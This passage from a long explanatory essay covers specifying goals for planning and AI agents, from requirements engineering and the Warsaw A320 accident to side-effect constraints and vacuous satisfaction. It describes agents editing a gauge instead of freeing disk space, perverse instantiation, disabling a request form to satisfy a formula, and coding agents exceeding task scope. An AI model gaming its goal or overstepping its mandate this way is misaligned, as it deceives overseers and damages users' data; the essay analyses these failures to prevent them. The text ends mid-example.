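Bozkurt and colleagues use the example to explain optimal strategies, not as a warning. But people presumably keep a robot charged so that it can do something. Their next formula does mention work: (F G `working` ∧ G F `charging`) ∨ F G `charging`. The robot must eventually either work forever while recharging again and again, or charge forever. Because "or" joins the two halves, a robot stuck in the trap cell still satisfies the formula. A designer who noticed the problem could add an atom `stuck` and require that it never be true, provided the state records whether the robot is stuck.

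### Domain assumptions

Software engineers faced the grounding problem long before anyone gave formulas to learning agents. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the standard account in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). They separate the machine, meaning the computer and its software, from the environment, meaning the part of the world the machine is supposed to affect. The customer's requirement is a condition on the environment, but the machine can observe and control only the few things it shares with the environment, such as switches and sensor signals.

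The account has three parts:

- R, the requirement, is what the customer wants to be true in the environment.
- S, the machine specification, is what the machine must do, stated only in terms of the signals it shares with the environment. (Zave and Jackson just call this the specification.)
- E contains the domain assumptions. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on their paper, defines these as statements about the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it.

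The design is correct if E, S ⊢ R, meaning that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. R is that the car rises to a floor and stops there. Under S, the machine switches off the motor when the sensor at that floor comes on. According to E, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

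If the mechanism wears and the car rises another 10 inches, it stops 1.75 inches too high. The machine still does what S requires. A test of the machine's signals alone will find nothing wrong, because the false statement is in E.

Some requirements have no suitable S. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but an ordinary lift has no signal that identifies which passenger pressed the button or which one left. A goal formula that expressed it would contain an atom whose truth value the available data don't determine.

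In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde points out that the assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. Contradictory statements entail everything, so with a contradictory E one could "prove" that any machine meets any requirement.

His own example is a car that releases its handbrake when the driver wants to start. The machine can't detect what the driver wants, so it measures the motor speed. The argument for this design is a chain of equivalences: the driver wants to start if and only if they press the accelerator, and they press the accelerator if and only if the motor speeds up. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the handbrake could release without anyone pressing the accelerator.

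Obstacle analysis, a method that van Lamsweerde helped develop, is a systematic search for such cases. The engineer negates an assumption, then uses known facts about the domain to work backwards to conditions that would make the negation true. The search stops at conditions specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. In the handbrake example, the search leads to the air conditioning, and the designers can then require that the air conditioning be off or give the driver a button. But the method depends on having the relevant facts, and engineers have no settled way to collect them. Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, found that the literature still lacks a systematic account of how to use such knowledge.

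### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The University of Bielefeld (1996) hosts a transcription of the accident report, which sets out the braking logic and a second-by-second timeline.

Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft had ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either of these in flight could cause a crash, so the automatic systems kept them locked until the aircraft was on the ground. But no sensor detects "on the ground" directly. The designers used signals from the two main landing gears instead:

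- Spoilers: (`strutL` ∧ `strutR`) ∨ (`fastL` ∧ `fastR`)
- Reversers: `strutL` ∧ `strutR`

`strutL` is true when the left gear's shock absorber is compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg, and `fastL` is true when the left wheels are turning at more than 72 knots. The atoms ending in R have the same meanings for the right gear. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also depended on wheel speed.

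The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right gear touched down first. The wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later.

| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
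| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | `strutR` becomes true |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | crew select full reverse thrust; nothing happens |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | `strutL` becomes true; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | spoilers fully out |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | end of the runway |

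The wheel brakes began working about four seconds after `strutL` became true. The crew thought both gears were down and had been trying to brake since the first contact, but they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the false statement was a domain assumption: if the aircraft is on the runway, both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels are turning fast. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers relied on a slightly different assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is false when the tyres slide on a film of water. That may help explain the behaviour of the spoilers and the wheel brakes, but not that of the reversers, which did not depend on wheel speed.

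How much the logic contributed is debatable. According to O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, the software met its specification, but the specification had overlooked a rare situation. The accident report attributes the accident to the crew's decisions. The crew did not react to a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The report mentions the braking design only as something that affected what the crew could do.

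A rough calculation suggests that the nine seconds mattered. After 15:33:57 the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 m/s² on average. At that rate it would have needed about 1,990 m to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 m left. This underestimates the stopping distance, because brakes work less well while the wings are still producing lift. The aircraft might therefore have run off the end anyway, though much more slowly.

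The designers could have used `strutL` ∨ `strutR`, which would have unlocked the reversers nine seconds earlier. But then one faulty switch could unlock them in the air. Requiring both signals makes a false detection of landing less likely, but increases the chance that a real landing goes undetected.

### Goals about sensors and goals about the world

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the indicator showed only whether the electromagnet that operated the valve was powered. An agent's goal could be "the valve is shut", which is a world goal, or "the indicator shows that the valve is shut", which is a sensor goal.

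When a machine simply reacts to its inputs, the gap between the two causes an occasional accident. An agent that searches for ways to make its formula true may use the gap deliberately. Say the disk agent can either clear the cache and the installers or edit the gauge that reports disk use. Clearing files might fail because a colleague saves something large at the wrong moment, so the probabilities could be:

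| Plan | Gauge reads below 90% | Disk is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache and the installers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Edit the gauge | 0.999 | 0 |

If the goal is about the gauge, the agent can satisfy it by editing the gauge. Making the gauge more accurate doesn't prevent this, because the gauge was accurate until the agent changed it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a similar example in which an agent that gets a reward when its camera shows a large pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips.

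An agent with a world goal scores each plan by what its model predicts about the disk. If the model treats the disk and the gauge as separate variables, editing the gauge doesn't change the predicted state of the disk, so it doesn't raise the plan's score. The agent also has a reason to keep the gauge accurate, because it needs good readings to plan.

The distinction matters even though the agent learns about the disk only through sensors. The table shows that the two goals lead to different plans, even with the same sensors and model. They differ in which of the model's predictions the agent uses to score a plan.

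Using the world goal requires somebody to trust the model. If the model is wrong about how deletion works, the agent can wrongly conclude that it has met the goal. Someone also has to know which variable in the model represents the disk. This is trivial when a person wrote the planner's model, because the variable has a name, but it may be very hard when a program learned the model from data. If the gauge and the disk agreed throughout the training data, a variable that looks like "disk use" could be tracking the gauge, and no test on that data would reveal it.

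An obvious defence is to use several sensors. Petersen suggests that rewards from several kinds of perception might be harder to fool than rewards from one, although he accepts that this helps less if the agent can alter its own reward system. Extra sensors do make tampering harder, but if the goal requires all of them to agree, they also bring back the Warsaw problem, where one late signal blocks a correct result.

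### Terms with vague boundaries

The atoms so far have had clear meanings, even when the sensors gave wrong readings, but many words that people use in goals are vague. For example, it is unclear whether the A320 was "on the runway" at 15:33:48, when one landing gear had touched down and the wings were still producing lift.

Jackson's remedy is to give each basic term a designation, an informal rule for recognising when the term applies. For Mother(x, y), the rule "x is the mother of y" leaves stepmothers and adoptive mothers unclear, so he prefers "x is the genetic mother of y". He accepts that every such rule will have hard cases and requires only that it be good enough for the environment in which people will use the system. For example, "b is a bird" may be adequate for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution.

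If a term has too many hard cases, he advises against using it as a basic term. An airline's "flight" has too many, because airlines cancel flights, split them between aircraft and combine them. Planes, take-offs and landings are easy to recognise, so he uses them to define a "trip" as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing. This definition is precise, but a trip is not quite what passengers mean by a flight.

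This works well when hard cases turn up only by chance, but an agent can produce them on purpose. Petersen considers the thought experiment of a very capable AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and asks whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. The answer about size alone would decide what the agent does. An ordinary paperclip is about 3 cm long, 1.5 million times as long as the tiny kind. Volume scales with the cube of length, so the metal in one ordinary paperclip would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ tiny ones, and an agent that counts those has no reason to make any others.

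A goal with a fixed target, such as "at least a million paperclips exist", gives the agent less reason to exploit the definition of a paperclip, because it can stop once it reaches the target. But if the agent prefers plans that use fewer resources, it will still make the smallest objects that meet the definition.

The definition of "paperclip" could also remove much of the danger. Petersen asks whether something still counts as a paperclip if the agent has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, an agent with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to leave the rest of the world alone. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but he argues that many would remain. If they showed the agent a sample and asked for more things like it, the agent would still need a definition of "like".

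Petersen concludes that such an agent would have to work out the details of its goal for itself. According to an old objection, which he traces to Hume, an agent learning a goal needs a standard for judging whether it has learned correctly, and that standard is then its real goal. Petersen replies that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and possible goals fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

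Coherence rules out a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres. But a goal that counts them and a goal that excludes them are both coherent, so coherence alone can't determine which one people meant. Petersen grants that critics can imagine a perfectly coherent agent that wants to maximise suffering. He hopes that any superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, together with coherence, lead to ethical behaviour, which is a much stronger claim than is needed to settle what a paperclip is.

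### When the agent's model changes

A term can be clear in one model of the world and have no meaning in the model that replaces it. Companies face a mild form of this problem when they change a database. Suppose an agent's goal is that invoice 17 is "paid", and a new version of the software replaces "paid" with "authorised" and "settled". The term "paid" in the formula no longer refers to anything, and somebody has to decide which new value counts as paid.

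An agent that improves its own model may have to make that decision without anyone to ask. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the set of states or things that a model contains. De Blanc's agent has a utility function as its goal, which gives each state of the old model a number. A goal formula is the special case in which the number is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

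De Blanc proposes translating between the models by comparing how they behave. The agent looks for a map from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. Acting in the new model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then acting in the old model. An exact match is often impossible, so he measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. A hill-climbing search then adjusts the map in small steps to reduce the total divergence. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to.

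A robot models a corridor as two cells, A on the left and B on the right. Its goal is to be in B, where the charger is. In this model, moving left always ends in A and moving right always ends in B. The robot then discovers that the corridor has three cells, 1, 2 and 3, and that each move takes it one cell in the chosen direction, unless it is already at that end.

| Move in the new model | Ends in | The same move in the old model ends in | What a perfect map would do |
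|---|---|---|---|
| Left from 1 | 1 | A | send 1 to A |
| Left from 2 | 1 | A | send 1 to A |
| Left from 3 | 2 | A | send 2 to A |
| Right from 1 | 2 | B | send 2 to B |
| Right from 2 | 3 | B | send 3 to B |
| Right from 3 | 3 | B | send 3 to B |

Cell 1 corresponds to A and cell 3 to B, but the table's two rows about cell 2 conflict. If the map sends cell 2 to B with probability p, those rows contribute a mismatch of −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. The translated goal therefore gives cell 1 a value of 0, cell 2 a value of ½ and cell 3 a value of 1.

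That seems a sensible answer, and the robot now has a goal it can act on. But the goal is no longer a plain yes-or-no condition, because cell 2 half satisfies it. More seriously, the calculation doesn't depend on where the charger is. If the socket is in cell 2, the robot will go to cell 3 and run out of power. The method preserves how the old states behaved, but the designer may have cared about something the old model never represented. For the same reason, the map will not distinguish a working charger from a dead one if both respond identically to everything the model describes.

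No method can recover information that was never in the old model, which is a reason for the agent to ask someone when it finds a new distinction that might matter. De Blanc's search is also practical only for small models, and hill climbing can stop at a map that no small step improves even though a better one exists.

Alignment researchers often discuss this problem using Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems to avoid the vagueness of human values. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent models the world as atoms, with carbon as one of the basic types, a programmer can write the goal down exactly.

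Suppose the agent then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the model has the type "carbon", so the amount of diamond is zero whatever the agent does, and every plan is equally good. A programmer who knows nuclear physics can define carbon as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, but must then decide whether carbon with eight neutrons counts as well as carbon with six, which the original goal left open. Programmers can't write such a definition for physics that nobody has discovered.

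The effect on prohibitions may be worse. If the rule is "never burn a diamond" and the new model contains no diamonds, the rule is always true in that model. People will probably notice an agent that can't achieve its goal, but one whose safety rule no longer restricts it may look normal.

The best reply is that a new model does not have to replace the old one. Chemists still talk about carbon even though they know about quarks, because atoms are a good approximate description of how the quarks behave. An agent could keep several levels of description and state its goal at the level where the terms make sense. This should work wherever the approximation holds, which includes nearly everything people deal with. It is less reliable for an agent that tries to maximise something, because the largest amount of "diamond" may lie under conditions where the approximation fails and it is unclear what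 counts as an atom. Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by giving the agent a purely mathematical goal, whose terms don't refer to the physical world.

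## Harm that the formula does not mention

Even when every term in a goal formula means what its author intended, the formula constrains only the facts it mentions. Two thought experiments from alignment research show what an agent might do to everything else.

### The outcome pump and perverse instantiation

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine and resets time until the user's chosen outcome occurs. The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's mother is inside. The pump doesn't take requests in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

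The patch fails because it forbids one way of killing her without requiring that she live. Adding that requirement would rule out both the explosion and the fall. But she could still survive with terrible burns, and Yudkowsky goes on to ask about her state of mind, the family dog and the lives of other people. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

How dangerous the pump is depends on how it selects outcomes. Suppose the user enters a yes-or-no goal, "she is outside within half an hour", and the pump resets time whenever this turns out false. The resets don't change the relative odds of the outcomes that satisfy the goal. If a rescue by firefighters had a chance of one in ten and an explosion that throws her clear had a chance of one in a million, the rescue is still 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. Yudkowsky's user instead enters a distance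 to increase, which shifts the odds towards extreme outcomes. A classical planner has a yes-or-no goal but lacks this protection against unusual outcomes. It chooses among satisfying outcomes only by the length or cost of the plan.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described "perverse instantiation", in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way that its programmers never considered and would hate. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. When the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

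Bostrom accepts that the AI may know full well that nobody meant this. But its final goal is smiles, so the programmers' intention matters to it only to the extent that knowing it helps produce smiles. Yudkowsky makes a compatible point in a note he added to his essay in 2024. He says the essay is about how much has to go into what an AI wants, and that he never meant that an AI would fail to understand human values. Both arguments assume an agent whose goal stays separate from its general understanding. Danaher mentions that critics such as Richard Loosemore see no need to build AI that way. A classical planner fits the assumption exactly, and modern language models fit it less clearly.

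The planner's indifference follows from how it tests the goal. If φ doesn't depend on an atom p, then φ has the same truth value in any two states that differ only in p, so the goal test cannot favour the state where p is true. This is why the disk agent gave up the thesis to save one step.

### Dont-disturb and restore

Well before either thought experiment, the planning researchers Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed a remedy in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They considered giving the agent a utility function, but the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Instead, they added two kinds of constraint that a planner can check while it builds a plan.

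They made the usual assumptions of classical planning: the agent knows the initial state completely, only the agent changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects listed in its description. In the definitions below, a plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and C is a logical sentence that may contain variables. A substitution θ replaces the variables with particular objects, and Cθ is the resulting instance of C.

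- A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n: if s₀ ⊨ Cθ, then sⱼ ⊨ Cθ.
- A plan satisfies restore(C), given the goal G, if for every θ: if s₀ ⊨ Cθ, then either sₙ ⊨ Cθ or G entails ¬Cθ.

Dont-disturb requires whatever was true at the start to stay true after every action. Restore applies only to the final state, so the agent may change things along the way if it changes them back by the end. Weld and Etzioni give the example restore(compressed(f)), under which an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again when it finishes.

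Both definitions begin with "if s₀ ⊨ Cθ", so the agent is responsible only for new violations. Suppose C requires that nobody can read a person's files, and one file is already readable when the agent starts. The agent doesn't have to fix that file, but it must not expose any others. The temporal formula G C would be false from the first state, so no plan could satisfy it.

Dont-disturb constraints can never conflict with each other, because a plan with no actions keeps every true instance true and so satisfies any set of them. For example, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) together only require the agent to leave P as it was, not to keep P both always true and always false. (Weld and Etzioni write this pair as one constraint on P ∧ ¬P. Taken literally, that would forbid nothing, because P ∧ ¬P is never true at the start.) For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold over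 a stretch of time, Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set is consistent.

Constraints can still conflict with the goal, so Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. An agent that can free disk space only by destroying valuable files must refuse, but an agent that can do its task only by leaving a file uncompressed should do the task. The formal definition of restore is slightly stricter, since it excuses the agent only when the goal itself contradicts the constraint. Their algorithm abandons any clean-up task it cannot complete.

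### The disk agent with a constraint

Suppose the owner adds `dont-disturb(onDisk(f) ∨ copied(f))`, which requires every file now on the disk to stay there or have a copy elsewhere. The goal is still `below90`, and the planner considers `delete(thesis)`.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner computes violation(E, C) for each of the action's effects E and each constraint C. The result is the condition under which E would make C false. For example, if E is ¬P and C is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, because losing P breaks the constraint only if Q is false too. A result of "false" means there is no conflict. The relevant effect of delete(thesis) is ¬onDisk(thesis), so the result is ¬copied(thesis), which means the deletion breaks the constraint if the thesis has no copy. The planner must then use one of four repairs.

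| Repair | When the planner can use it | For delete(thesis) |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing | No, the thesis is on the disk |
| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition S, so the agent makes S false first | No, deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The agent can ensure that the violation condition is false after the action | Yes, if it can make a copy |
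| Refuse | Always | Drop the action and look for another |

Confrontation would work for a cleaning command that erases only folders marked as temporary, because the agent could remove a folder's mark before running the command.

To evade, the planner works out what must be true before the deletion for copied(thesis) to be true after it. Deleting the original doesn't affect the copy, so the condition is copied(thesis) itself, which becomes a new subgoal. If the agent has an action archive(f) that copies a file to tape, the plan is archive(thesis), delete(thesis), which leaves the disk at 87% and a copy of the thesis on tape.

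Without an archive action, the planner rejects delete(thesis) and tries the cache and the installers. But the constraint covers every file, and the cache and installers have no copies either, so the agent can delete nothing and must turn down the whole request. This is a false reject, caused by the same rule that protected the thesis. The owner can fix it by weakening the constraint to onDisk(f) ∨ copied(f) ∨ disposable(f), which lets the agent clear the cache and the installers once somebody has marked them as disposable.

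### Cost and limits

The test is fast. Each call takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of basic effects of the action and c is the number of atoms, negated or not, in the constraint when written as an "and" of "or" clauses. For the disk, that means a handful of comparisons. Its effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves fewer plans to explore, which can speed up the search, but the safe plan may lie much deeper, and the planner may never stop searching for one.

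The method for restore is simpler and less reliable. The planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness, then adds clean-up tasks. Suppose the agent can read an old message either by opening it, which permanently marks it as read, or by searching the mail file. If the planner chooses to open the message, no later action can remove the mark. Letting the planner go back and change its choice would solve this, but it might then have to search every possible plan. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they tried, mainly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

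Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that an agent may need to use up some resources, and that finding the plan that uses the fewest can mean examining every plan. Their constraints also don't cover harm through inaction, which the second half of Asimov's First Law forbids. The constraints could be extended so that the agent prevents violations by other people, but it wouldn't know what those people were trying to do or when they had finished. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. They left open how to handle trade-offs without too much computation, and how an agent should cope when its information is incomplete or when things other than its own actions change the world.

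### Replacing the hand-written list

Some later planners try to do without the list, and others keep it but search more efficiently. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022), for example, the goal's author writes a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, and the planner learns which states inevitably lead to it becoming true.

An agent can count the facts it changes instead of being told which ones to preserve. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a large task nobody can tell in advance which facts the agent can preserve without making the goal impossible. The paper defines a plan's disruption as the number of atoms whose values differ between the initial and final states, and minimises a weighted sum of disruption and cost. In its example, a truck can deliver two packages by two routes of equal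 cost. The route that leaves the truck in a new place has a disruption of 6, and the route that returns it to its starting point has a disruption of 4.

In the disk example, an agent that minimises disruption wrongly deletes the thesis, because that changes only two atoms, `thesis` and `below90`, while deleting the cache and the installers changes three. If the model has an atom for every file, deleting a cache of thousands of small files counts as even more disruptive. Pozanco and colleagues treat all atoms equally and leave weights to future work.

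Two versions of a penalty for disruption were tested on 1,847 standard planning tasks. The exact version checks every atom after the agent reaches the goal and penalizes each change. An approximate version adds the penalty to each action, so it penalizes opening a door even if the plan later closes it. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, an ordinary planner solved 948 tasks, the approximate version up to 893 and the exact version at most 138. With the most weight on disruption, the exact version found a less disruptive plan than the ordinary planner in 37% of the tasks that both solved. In most tasks, the best plan without the penalty was already the least disruptive.

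That last result may not hold in real settings. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) points out that people usually write planning problems for a particular task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. It also argues that whether a change is harmful depends on who it affects. *Be Considerate* (2021) likewise argues that an agent does not need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

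Klassen and colleagues define side effects by what other agents can no longer do after a plan has run. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but cannot reach it from the final one. It has a policy side effect if a particular way of reaching a goal no longer works, even though another way might. The planner receives a weighted list of other agents' possible goals and minimises the total weight of those it makes unreachable.

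The main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. Animals cannot cross oily ground, so the direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three patches of oil. If it cleans the right ones, only one of the animals' three goals stays out of reach.

The program finds such a plan by turning the problem into an ordinary planning problem with costs. Once the truck reaches the factory, the planner saves a copy of the state. It then tries to reach each animal's goal using that animal's actions, resets the state between attempts, and adds a penalty for every goal it leaves unmet. The complete plan with the lowest total cost starts with the least harmful route for the truck.

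Klassen and colleagues used twelve problems, two of which were copies of a third with irrelevant objects added. The totals for the other ten were:

| What the planner minimises | Unrequested changes | Other agents' plans broken | Other agents' goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about side effects | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Unrequested changes | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken plans | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

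Counting changes helped only modestly, and in one problem the planner cut the changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan. Protecting goals worked better, but planning took 14 to 97 seconds per problem, plus the time needed to convert it, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. The researchers chose settings where agents easily get in each other's way, so the totals don't show how often the method would help elsewhere. Goal protection also covers only the next goal someone pursues after the agent has finished.

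Reinforcement learning research uses related ideas. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. This requires a distribution of future tasks instead of a definition of side effects. The reward measures the agent's own abilities, so it can miss effects on others. As Klassen and colleagues observe, a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents cannot. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related penalty and adjusts its strength while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

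An agent can also do harm by changing what people know. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, simulated a robot that cooks in a shared kitchen before a person comes in. An ordinary robot put the dishes back in whichever cupboard was quicker. Nothing was broken or missing, but the person looked in the old place first and wasted seven steps. A person who would check only one cupboard never finished. In another test, the robot's shortest path knocked over a "wet floor" sign, and the person slipped. A robot that took the person's likely beliefs into account avoided all these harms by taking four extra steps for the dishes and two for the sign. But the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, and a real robot would have to learn it.

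### Is the list any easier to write than the goal?

Each of these planners still needs someone to supply protected facts, weights, other agents' goals or a model of what people believe. If that information is complete only when it covers everything people care about, Yudkowsky's objection applies to it as much as to the goal.

People can reuse a list of constraints. A constraint with a variable covers every file on the disk, and the owner can keep it for every later request, even though the goal changes each time. Reuse spreads the work of writing the list over many requests, but it doesn't make the list complete.

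An incomplete list also helps less than it appears to. Adding a constraint never creates a new false accept, because it can only shrink the set of outcomes the planner accepts, but it can change which false accept the planner chooses. Suppose the disk also holds the only copy of 10 GB of family photographs, and the agent has no permission to touch the installers. If the owner protects only the thesis, the planner deletes the photographs. Klassen and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own method, a robot that protects the goals on its list could disrupt the environment more and block goals that nobody listed.

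A commenter in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, suggested instead a blanket rule that the AI should make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argued that an AI unable to understand "disturbing the world" could not understand "make ten paperclips" either. This argument fails for a formula, because making paperclips disturbs something, so the formula must specify which disturbances count. It could count the atoms disturbed, but an agent following that rule deletes the thesis. The argument is stronger for an agent that works from ordinary language and already has a good idea of what people would mind.

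An agent that asks users questions can reduce how much they have to think of in advance. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), the agent may change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted, and it can ask about others. If the user forgets to permit something, they have to answer a question or the task fails, whereas forgetting to prohibit something could lead to the loss of the thesis. But the agent can ask only about features that its model contains. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect models learned from data to make matters both worse and better. Users won't know every term in such a model, so they will leave more out of their goals. But a large vocabulary may also let the planner detect side effects that no user thought of.

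Experiments with language-model agents can test whether general knowledge can replace a list of harms to avoid. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it described the action and the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Across five combinations of model and software, the agent changed something it shouldn't have or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted.

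In runs where agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing else 68% of the time when the instruction fully specified the target, and 9% of the time when the target was vaguest. They acted almost as often when a mistake would reach shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They almost never refused, although some often asked a question. None of the models is among today's strongest, and the researchers had switched off the usual requests for confirmation. Still, the results suggest that agents with a good deal of general knowledge do not reliably use it to limit harm.

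Penalties also help language-model agents, but only partly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that ask each other for favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the risky favours. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

The difficulty of writing the list seems to depend mostly on how far the agent's actions reach. To score their tests, Ji and colleagues had to list, for every task, the objects the agent should change and everything it had to leave alone. They could do this because each task ran in a small, closed environment. In tasks that changed a single object, agents exceeded the proper scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of task. In tasks that worked through shared systems, such as traffic routing or storage limits, they exceeded it in 60% and 77% of runs.

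Ji and colleagues recommend, among other things, a barrier outside the agent. The operating system would intercept calls that delete whole folders or change live services, and block them or ask a person. This is close to a dont-disturb constraint, but it lists dangerous operations, which are far fewer than valuable things. However, the barrier would also interrupt the agent when it tried to clear the cache.

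## Making a formula true without doing the task

The side effects so far came from what a formula leaves out. An agent can also exploit the logical form of what the author did write, and the usual culprit is "if … then …". In logic, "if A then B" has these truth values:

| A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

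An agent can therefore make the formula true either by bringing about B or by preventing A. Logicians call it vacuous satisfaction when the formula is true only because A never happens.

Suppose a hospital's goal is "every patient is healthy", or ∀x (patient(x) → healthy(x)). The hospital has three patients, and two of them are ill. Treating those two makes the formula true, but so does sending all three home, because patient(x) is then false for every x and the implication holds automatically. Requiring that at least one patient remain doesn't help much, because the agent can send only the ill ones home.

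A goal about events over time can be satisfied the same way. Suppose the disk agent also handles colleagues' requests for space, with the goal G(request → F grant), or "every request is eventually granted". The agent could satisfy this by finding space for each request or by disabling the request form. If nobody can make a request, the formula stays true and the agent never has to free any space.

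Vacuous truth is often what people want, though. If nobody asks for space one day, the agent has done nothing wrong, and a formula that required a request every day would wrongly reject its work. Vacuous truth becomes a problem when the agent itself prevents requests, for example by disabling the request form. A formula built only from `request` and `grant` has the same truth value in both cases, because neither atom is ever true in either.

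A fairly good repair for the hospital goal is to fix the group in advance, so that everyone who is a patient now must be healthy at the end. The agent can't change who was a patient at the start, so discharging people doesn't help it satisfy the goal. However, the goal no longer covers anyone admitted later. For requests, the owner can require that the form stay open. Software can detect some vacuous formulas before an agent uses them. Mathematicians have a similar problem with theorems whose hypotheses nothing satisfies.

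### Winning by breaking an assumption

Controller synthesis depends heavily on "if … then …" formulas. Engineers write the goal as Ass → Gua, meaning that if their assumptions about the environment hold, the system meets its guarantees. This form is still in use. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, give a robot a task of this kind, with assumptions about when another robot will move out of its way.

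In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) illustrate the fault with the example of a football coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

A small example from Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, shows a synthesis program doing the equivalent. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells:

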